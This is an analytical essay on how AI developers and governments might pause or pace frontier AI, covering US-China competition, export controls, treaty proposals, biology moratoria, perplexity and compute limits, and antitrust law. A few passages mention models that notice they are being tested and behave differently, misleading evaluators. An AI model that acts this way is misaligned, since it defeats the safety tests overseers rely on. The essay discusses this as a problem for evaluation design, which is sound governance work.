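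Chinese developers publish most of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and train further. Roughly 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face derive from Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. A newcomer anywhere can therefore start from a model only a little over half a year behind the American frontier. A pause would make entry even easier, because the frontier would stop advancing.

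However, Chinese companies are close behind partly because they learn from American models. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. According to ChinaTalk, the think tank IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese labs make up half of that lead. If American companies released no new models, Chinese companies would soon have less to copy.

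As a rough calculation, suppose American companies have a lead of 6.5 months and work at half speed for a year while Chinese companies keep their normal pace. The lead would shrink to half a month. If the lack of new models to copy slowed Chinese progress to three quarters of its normal speed, the lead would still be 3.5 months. If American companies stopped completely, their lead would disappear in 6.5 months at the normal Chinese pace and in just under nine months at the slower one.

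ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, and would lose less if its companies only held back finished models. That is plausible for a moderate slowdown, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Chinese labs could also keep learning from models already on the market. Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but resellers still give Chinese users access through servers abroad.

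### Chips and cloud computing

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to Hollywood's best cinemas. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Anthropic's head of national security policy says that the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan together have a large advantage in making chips. Anthropic benefits from export controls because they restrain its Chinese competitors, but few people dispute his claim.

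The companies that control this bottleneck want to sell, so governments have to impose the controls. Hollywood's studios gained from the Code because it protected the whole industry from boycotts, whereas Nvidia would lose customers if it refused to supply a developer that kept training. Licensing rules allow Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, but nothing better, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including those for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

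Renting is a serious gap in export controls. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes how Chinese companies use the best American chips remotely through data centres in Southeast Asia. But rented capacity is easier to cut off than chips already sold. A cloud company can close an account within a day, while a chip in a customer's own data centre keeps working for years. Export controls therefore limit how fast an outsider's computing power grows but do little about what it already has.

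Buyers also look for substitutes. According to The Straits Times, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China has ordered few H200s while it builds its own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind". If he is right, the bottleneck may last long enough for a pause of a year or two, but not one of several decades. Each new restriction gives China more reason to develop its own supply.

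China can retaliate because it controls a bottleneck of its own. It supplies rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and it makes many of the components in American data centres. NDTV reports that the United States has hesitated to punish chip smuggling and distillation for fear of losing these supplies.

The same bottleneck would be easier to use for a pause among American developers. All five depend heavily on chips made by TSMC, including those Google designs for itself. Any developer that refused to join would have trouble expanding if the American government blocked its chip deliveries and Amazon, Microsoft and Google would not rent it computing capacity. But Google is a frontier developer, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in others, so the cloud companies could not be neutral enforcers.

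### What the US-China dialogue has produced

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the talks and held a first session that month.

The two governments still had to settle what would count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. He says the two would then have to agree on when to tell each other, for example when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent hoped the two sides would also exchange methods for testing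 advanced models before the next summit.

Presidents Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained open and that the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

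None of these agreements limits training. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular talks might build some trust, but neither country has had to give up anything it wanted to develop. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries' relations allow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

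Both governments have rejected Amodei's call to slow down. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, argues that China takes the risks of AI seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident might change its policy on open weights, but she expects China would then restrict its models without telling others what had happened, which would do little to help a joint pause.

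### A proposed treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a binding deal in which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards AI far smarter than humans, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks such AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods.

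The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would be strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's top-end H100s could operate only in monitored buildings.

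If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI to a third every year. After two years of such progress, the same 16 chips could reach the same level of AI in about 80 days. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms, although they accept that banning research is normally a bad idea.

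Their plan for outsiders combines the methods of the Montreal Protocol with control of a bottleneck. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then economic sanctions, and finally other measures to disrupt a dangerous project. A founding coalition of the United States and China would be much better placed to do this than three average countries in the linear model, because nearly every other country depends on at least one of them.

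The two founders would be harder to satisfy. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up the American lead. China would give up its chance to overtake and would have to admit inspectors. The two would govern the agreement through a joint council, which other powerful states might later join. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of their study of hardware guarantees, point out that if every major power on such a council must approve a new rule, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. If a majority can decide, it might use the rules against a particular country, so major powers would probably insist on a veto.

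Scher and colleagues say the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A year later, the official dialogue was at roughly that stage.

### Whether to stop before there is a deal

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. He says it should then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China is determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while trying to slow China down.

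Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He favours coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls in place.

They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead could provide, so he considers a deal with China probably unavoidable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make AI safe. The same objection could apply to anyone who is confident that it will take decades, since nobody has yet made such a system safe.

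The evidence from late 2026 favours Amodei on feasibility. Both governments have refused to slow down, and their talks have not yet covered training. But political feasibility can change. In a trust dilemma, each country might hold back if it expected the other to, and refusing to discuss a pause would keep both from learning whether the other would. Amodei's claim that a pause is undesirable is harder to judge, because it depends on how likely a disaster is and how much worse it would be if China led.

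Lifland's plan also has a timing problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. Negotiators would therefore have about six months to agree on limits, inspections and penalties before the American lead was gone. A slowdown would give them longer but would be a weaker signal to China that the United States was willing to stop.

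## What starts a pause, who judges it and what ends it

Companies that agree to pause still have to state which event starts the pause (the trigger) and which event ends it (the release condition). If the trigger is vague, a company can claim that it hasn't happened yet, and a company that gains from the pause can keep finding reasons to prolong it if the release condition is vague. Biologists faced both problems in three research moratoria, which began in 1974, 2012 and 2014.

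### Three research moratoria

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA. One kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The group feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. The letter had no legal force, but several of its signers were among the few people who could do the experiments.

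About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to replace the halt with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous would stay off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued similar rules for the laboratories it funded. Berg later said that researchers everywhere had observed the halt, and no clear breach is known.

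The NIH rules came under more strain once a valuable product was in sight. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing other groups to copy the gene for insulin, and it used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Private companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the rules.

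The second moratorium concerned bird flu. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012 they and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They extended the halt while governments wrote safety rules, and ended it on 23 January 2013. Researchers in the United States or on American grants had to wait to resume until the American rules came out the next month.

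The third pause began after accidents at American government laboratories in 2014, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. In October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It asked scientists who were already funded to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which the NIH later exempted. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a new procedure for reviewing such proposals.

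| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 influenza | Gain-of-function funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two kinds of experiment | Work that could help H5N1 spread among mammals | New federal money for risky work on three kinds of virus |
| Who judged | The scientists | The scientists | The US government |
| Release condition | A better understanding of the hazards, or ways to contain them | The passing of 60 days, for public discussion | A new federal policy |
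| Actual length | 7 months | 12 months | 38 months |

All three pauses ended because someone wrote a procedure for allowing the work, not because anyone showed the work was safe. A procedure is easier to produce than a proof of safety, so a pause that requires a procedure is more likely to end. But the scientists or officials who write it also decide how long the pause lasts, and the H5N1 halt lasted six times as long as its participants had announced.

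The funding pause also shows how much can depend on a definition. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that funded work in Wuhan, whether the pause applied to its plan to build hybrid bat coronaviruses. The NIH decided it did not, provided EcoHealth stopped and reported at once if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, and EcoHealth replied that it had reported it in 2018. Even with a numerical limit, the two disagreed about whether EcoHealth had met the terms, and the NIH had relied on EcoHealth to report its own results.

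AI developers would find a pause harder to keep than these scientists did. A flu laboratory lost some papers and perhaps some staff during a year's delay, but it had no customers to lose. Most laboratories depended on a few public funders, which could stop paying. Scientists also gain credit mainly by publishing, so a forbidden experiment was of little use to anyone who kept it secret. A company, however, can profit for months from a model it trained in secret.

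### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a five-step scheme in which AI developers pause when a trigger is met.

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
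4. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds precautions.
5. Developers resume once they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would also stop releasing similar models, restrict access to those already on the market and hold back related publications. Alaga and Schuett were less certain that developers should stop the related research. Developers who continued it could apply everything they had learned as soon as the pause ended.

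The paper describes four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds a developer to it. In the second, the developers agree beforehand on when they will all pause. In the third, one auditor tests several developers' models, and every developer agrees to pause if any model fails. The auditor's contracts would let it notify the other developers of a failure, so they wouldn't have to rely on a rival to announce its own. In the fourth, a law requires both the tests and the pause. The second version in particular could conflict with antitrust law.

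The scheme's main difficulty is its trigger, since Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a model has to be to start a pause. They want a high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also don't want to miss any dangerous model. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Each respondent could have imagined a different threshold, so the survey doesn't show that they would agree on when to pause.

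False alarms are also more likely when one company's failed test pauses every company. Suppose five developers each test one harmless model a quarter, and each model has a 5% chance of failing. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, in a quarter and 64% in a year. Requiring a second failed test before the joint pause would cut the yearly chance to about 5% if the two tests' errors were independent, because a harmless model would fail both only 0.25% of the time.

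A developer may also avoid looking for dangers. Alaga and Schuett expect some to skip the tests, which take time. Coordinated pausing makes this less tempting, because a company that finds a danger no longer stops alone while its rivals catch up. But it may tempt a company that is far behind to report a failure, since it could gain time by halting the leader.

The scheme also depends on deciding which models are "similar". The paper leaves open whether to compare models by architecture, size, training data or computing power. A company could therefore accept that a rival's model was dangerous and still claim that its own was different enough to continue. And nobody can restrict access to a model whose weights are already public.

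### When each company waits for the others

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* made a pause conditional on other developers near the frontier also holding back, and on everyone being able to verify this. It did not tie a pause to a failed test. The two conditions protect Anthropic from losing ground to a rival that refuses to stop or only pretends to.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls a conditional pledge "a pledge that never has to be kept", since one rival will always refuse. That may prove true, but such a pledge can still be useful in a trust dilemma. If each of the five companies promises to pause once the other four do, the promises are kept whether all five pause or none does. A coordinating body could collect the promises and announce a common starting date once it had all five, much as the Montreal Protocol took effect only after enough countries had ratified it.

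Verification would still have to come first, and the companies would need agreed reasons to start and end a pause. Several proposals from late 2026 try to supply these.

| Rule | What it measures | Who decides | How a company could game it | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Dangerous abilities | A government, with licensed testers | Testing too gently | Safeguards that match the ability |
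| Perplexity limit | How well a model predicts text | The developers, by agreement | Making gains that the score misses | An agreed advance in monitoring |
| Cap on research computing | Chips used to improve AI | A regulator or the developers | Recording research as customer service | A date or condition in the agreement |
| Waiting period | Days since training ended | Congress, with an agency that can add time | Splitting a big advance into small ones | The calendar |

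### Capability thresholds

The oldest of these ideas is to link each dangerous ability to a safeguard. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to ensure that customers could not easily get such help, or else delay the model. By late 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a framework of this kind.

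Testing for such an ability directly is difficult. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests starting with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Developers would then design tests that are easier to run, such that a model that failed one would almost certainly fail the limit eval. They could use these tests to clear weak models, but not to decide what to do about a model that passed.

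Amodei wants the law to give the government part of this decision. His proposal of 30 November 2026 would let it block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He asks for a defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputed judgements under any process, because the science of assessing these risks is still weak.

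Companies would also write much of the evidence. Thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law, separate from the policy it follows. A tester could catch some of this by running the experiments independently. But models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and a model that behaves differently under test could mislead even an honest tester.

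Other critics want a pause with no condition for ending it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would end arguments about when to restart, but lawmakers would still have to define what level of AI it forbids, and a definition that was too strict would be hard to correct.

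### Limits based on perplexity

Most language models learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. Later training teaches it to reason, write code and answer questions. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text outside its training data.

Suppose a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

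*H* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

and its perplexity is *e*^*H*. If the model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the product is 0.1, so *H* = (ln 10)/3, or 0.77, and the perplexity is 2.15. On average the model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1, so a lower score is better.

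OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published on 22 November 2026, gives the company's scores on its internal code. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
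| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| The next range | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects AI to speed up research on pretraining, perhaps as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring will keep up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, endorse the approach and say the criteria for crossing the first limit should focus on how well people can monitor the models.

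Developers can measure perplexity without guessing which dangerous ability will appear next, but they can't tell from it which abilities have appeared. Nobody could have predicted from a score of 0.76 that a model would start solving open problems in mathematics. The perplexity limit is therefore a precaution against unknown abilities, and developers would still need separate tests for the known ones.

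A perplexity limit would also have missed much of the progress since 2023. Thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's gains in that period came from training after pretraining, which perplexity does not capture. A company that reached the limit could stop pretraining and keep improving its model by other means.

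Scores from different companies are hard to compare too. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, but one company's software divides the text into 250 tokens and the other's into 200. If the first model's log-perplexity is 0.80, the second's is 1.00, because the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. Dividing the total by bytes instead gives about 0.29 bits per byte for both models. This correction works only if the companies test on the same text, and a company could still keep its score above a limit by training on less material of the kind in the test.

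Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. It scored its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, split into tokens the same way, and got 0.819, according to thezvi. But OpenAI could hardly give its private code to every rival, and once companies had the test they could tune their models to it. An auditor could instead keep a secret set of text and score every company's models on it.

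Limits on log-perplexity are also hard to space because nobody knows the lowest score a model can reach. Text is partly unpredictable, so that minimum is above 0. An improvement from 0.8 to 0.7 removes a fifth of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.3, but half of it if the minimum is 0.6. Equal improvements remove a larger share of the remaining avoidable error as scores approach the minimum, so evenly spaced limits could allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

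A common limit at a fixed level would also let other companies catch up with the leader, because the leader would reach it and stop first. A halt that starts on the same day for everyone would preserve the leader's advantage. Companies behind the leader therefore have more reason than the leader to support a common limit. OpenAI's support is notable if it leads in pretraining, although that support commits it to little while nobody has said what the limit would be.

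Pachocki's proposal gives no number or starting date (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that Altman and Brockman do not say who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. On 4 December, Kaplan responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), so the two companies had at least begun to share the data that a common limit would require. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks that limits based on it alone have drawbacks a complete system would need to offset.

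### Caps on research computing, and waiting periods

The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland considers this more promising than blocking models that lack matching safeguards. Under a cap, nobody has to decide whether a model is dangerous, so companies have less to dispute. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary business, even when the same agents write code for customers and test new training methods.

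A fixed cap on computing power also allows more capable models as methods improve. An agreement could lower the cap on a schedule, but the parties would have to guess the rate of improvement in advance. If they guessed too high, the cap would tighten faster than they intended. thezvi quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity to computing power as the measure, because a model's perplexity score reflects gains in efficiency.

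A waiting period would delay the use of new AI models to build better ones. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models, and allowing an agency to extend the wait. The delay would give people time to study a model before its successors depended on it. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety and security research.

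The length of a waiting period is easy to check, but the events that start it are not. A company could delay declaring a model finished or release its improvements in small steps. Twelve monthly updates of 3% add up to a 43% improvement in a year, although no single update looks significant. A better rule would compare each update with the last model that completed a waiting period. The exemption for safety work also needs care. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies, and better tools for supervising AI agents might also make those agents better at research.

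### How much time these rules would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delays caused by two waiting periods and by Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run by six weeks. Its model of AI progress has two main milestones. At the first, AI matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. At the second, AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives these median delays.

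| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| One pretraining run postponed by 6 weeks | 2–3 days | 2–3 days |

(For the postponed run, he gives one estimate for the arrival of dangerous capabilities in general.)

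The estimate for the longer waiting period assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimate assumes that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. He stresses that the figures are medians of wide distributions and thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect of the postponement.

A waiting period delays the first milestone by about its own length and the second by nearly twice as much, probably because it applies to each new model and each model helps build the next. Postponing a run delays only one step, and the company's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. They can use those improvements in the later run, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

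The figures depend on how much AI contributes to research in the model. If human researchers, experiments or a shortage of chips limit progress more than they do in the model, a rule that only keeps new AI models out of research will delay progress less. The AI Futures Project favours a much longer slowdown, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate what these modest measures achieve. Its estimates measure only the extra time, and the benefit depends on how people use it. Six weeks spent protecting an AI model from theft could be valuable even if the next model was delayed by only three days.

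### One pause from failed test to restart

Suppose companies A to E agree to stop if an auditor finds that any of their models breaks into a simulated company network without help in at least 20% of attempts. They may restart a model when it succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts with its safeguards on. Three judges on fixed salaries settle disputes.

| Day | What happens | What a member could dispute |
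|---|---|---|
| 0 | C's model succeeds in 13 of 50 attempts, and C stops training it | Whether the result was luck |
| 3 | It succeeds in 52 of 200 new attempts, and the auditor notifies everyone | Whether the auditor gave the model unfair help |
| 4 | A, B and E stop, but D says its model is different | Which models are similar |
| 14 | D's model passes its own test, and D resumes | Whether D may gain on the others |
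| 60 | C finds the cause and adds safeguards | How much C must tell its rivals |
| 70 | C's model succeeds in 4 of 200 attempts | Whether it recognised the test |
| 90 | The judges allow a restart | Whether a company whose model still fails must wait |

C has a reasonable case for disputing the result on day 0, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed 13 or more times in 50 attempts about 19% of the time. The second test is much stronger evidence, because the same model would succeed 52 or more times in 200 attempts only about 2% of the time. The agreement should make C stop training while the auditor repeats the test. Otherwise C could gain training time by disputing every result.

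D's objection on day 4 would be easier to settle with a rule written beforehand. Until the auditor had tested a model, the agreement could treat it as similar to C's if it was trained with at least half as much computing power. D would lose ten days if its objection was right, but the others would not have to trust D's description of its own model. After D resumed training, the auditor would have to keep testing its model, because a model that was safe on day 14 might not be safe on day 40.

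On day 60, C's rivals need to know enough about the fault to fix their own models, but they might learn from a full account how to build a more capable one. The auditor could pass on the safeguard and a way of testing it, without the details of C's training. The result on day 70 looks convincing, since a model with a true rate of 5% would succeed in four or fewer of 200 attempts only about 3% of the time. But that calculation assumes the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Before relying on the figure, the judges could ask for a test disguised as ordinary work, or for evidence from inside the model.

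Suppose that on day 90 the models from B, C and E have all passed but A's has not. A would have to wait alone while four rivals trained, and if it was ahead, it could lose its whole lead. The company with the most dangerous model would therefore be the most tempted to leave. The other four could wait for A, which would keep it in the agreement but let one company's failure hold up everyone. They could also give A the safeguards and engineers it needs to pass sooner, which would set them back less than another month's delay.

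The agreement also has to cover what happens if the judges reach no decision. If the pause lapses after a set time, a company that wants to restart only has to delay the proceedings. A company that is behind can prolong the pause by raising repeated objections if it continues until the judges lift it. A workable compromise would end the pause after 180 days unless two of the three judges voted to renew it for another 60 days, publishing their reasons each time. The flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year without any such vote, but they had far less to lose by waiting than AI companies would.

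## Antitrust law and the backing of the state

The agreement between companies A to E would be a contract among competitors to stop work on their products. American law forbids many such contracts, so the state could end the pause even if all five companies kept their promises. The state could instead exempt the agreement, or pass a law extending the pause to companies that never signed.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

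Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so the courts have long applied the section only to unreasonable restraints. They have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

Some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and plain agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without asking about their effects or motives. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible, but they still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

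Which legal test a court applies often decides the case, and Holland & Knight expects the same for an agreement to pace AI. Customers who sue and win can collect three times their loss. Prosecutors can also seek fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive, although they usually reserve criminal charges for secret cartels.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so a company doesn't violate it by pausing on its own initiative or because a statute requires it to.

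### College football on television

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which organises American college sport, controlled its members' football broadcasts for 33 years. The University of Pennsylvania had televised all its home games since 1940. Other colleges feared that fans would stay at home, and in January 1951 the members voted 161 to 7 to limit broadcasts. The first plan limited each area to one televised game a week, with none on three of the season's ten Saturdays, and limited each team to two appearances.

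Pennsylvania announced that it would keep televising all its home games. The NCAA declared it a member in bad standing, and the four colleges due to play there that season refused to come. Pennsylvania gave in. It could have found a broadcaster without the NCAA, but it needed other members to play against.

The limits cost the strongest teams more as television money grew. One weekend in 1981, about 200 stations showed Oklahoma against Southern California and four showed Appalachian State against The Citadel, yet all four colleges received the same fee. Under the plan that began in 1982, ABC and CBS each promised at least $131.75 million over four years, and no college could appear more than six times in two years.

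Many of the leading football colleges had formed their own group, the College Football Association. In 1981 it negotiated a rival contract with NBC that offered its members more appearances and more money. The NCAA threatened to penalise any college that took part, in other sports as well as football. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued, and a court temporarily barred the NCAA from carrying out the threat. Most of the group's members still refused to commit, and the NBC contract collapsed. A college that valued its place in the NCAA's basketball tournament had a lot to lose if the court later ruled for the NCAA.

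In June 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for the universities by seven votes to two. It would normally have condemned a limit on output without further inquiry, but it applied the rule of reason because sports teams have to agree on some things, such as rules and schedules, to have anything to sell. The plan still failed because it raised prices and reduced the number of televised games. The Court did not accept that colleges could limit broadcasts to protect ticket sales from competition.

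Broadcasts multiplied the next season and the price of each game fell sharply. The College Football Association went on selling games for many of the same colleges, but it could not punish them by withholding championships or opponents. Notre Dame left for its own contract with NBC in 1990, the Southeastern Conference followed with CBS in 1994, and the group closed in 1997. The NCAA had kept its members in line even when obeying was expensive, and it lost control only when a court took away its right to punish them.

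### Safety as a defence

The football colleges were protecting their income, but the engineers in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) made a more sympathetic argument. The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs that endangered the public.

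The Supreme Court did not decide whether that was true. It called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead recounts. Congress had chosen competition, so an industry that thought competition too dangerous had to ask Congress for an exception.

AI developers could argue that a pause differs from the engineers' rule, which applied to every project, safe or not, and affected clients who could pay for a better design if they feared a bad one. A pause could be limited to models that had failed a test, and most of the people it protected would not be customers. Felstead thinks a court might treat such a pause more charitably, but he doesn't expect judges to welcome the argument that competition itself is the danger.

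An agreement to slow research can itself be an antitrust offence. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay equipment that reduced smog. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An AI pause would differ from these cases because it would hold back a technology that might harm the public rather than one that protects it. The European case also means that American permission would not be enough for a company that sells in Europe.

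### Texas oil

Texas went from voluntary limits on oil production to binding ones within a few years. Under American law at the time, oil belonged to whoever pumped it up, even if it had flowed from under a neighbour's land, so an owner who held back could lose the oil. In 1929 the industry's trade association proposed keeping production at the previous year's level, but the Attorney General said that the federal oil board had no power to exempt such a plan from antitrust law.

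In October 1930 a driller found the East Texas field, the largest yet discovered in the United States. Its many small owners needed cash, and attempts to limit production voluntarily failed. By August 1931 the field was producing close to a million barrels a day. Oil had sold for about a dollar a barrel the year before, and some East Texas producers were now selling theirs for less than 15 cents.

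The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil as well as railways, had already set quotas that spring. Producers ignored them, and in July a federal court ruled that the commission could not limit output merely to support the price. In August the governor sent in the National Guard to close the wells. The Supreme Court later held that he had no right to do this. The legislature gave the commission wider powers in November 1932.

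Even then, producers got around the quotas, because the state's authority stopped at its border. They pumped "hot oil" above their quotas at night and sent it to other states. President Roosevelt banned interstate trade in hot oil in July 1933. The Supreme Court struck down the legal basis of his ban in January 1935, and six weeks later Congress restored the ban by passing the Connally Hot Oil Act. The Act did not stop producers from pumping too much, but it made it illegal for pipelines and railways to carry the surplus out of Texas.

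The price stayed around a dollar for most of the next few years. The commission went on setting limits for decades, and OPEC's founders later took it as a model. Demand also recovered after 1933 and other oil states adopted similar limits, so the federal law was not the only reason the price held steady. But private restraint had failed and producers had evaded state quotas before the law passed, and the quotas generally held afterwards.

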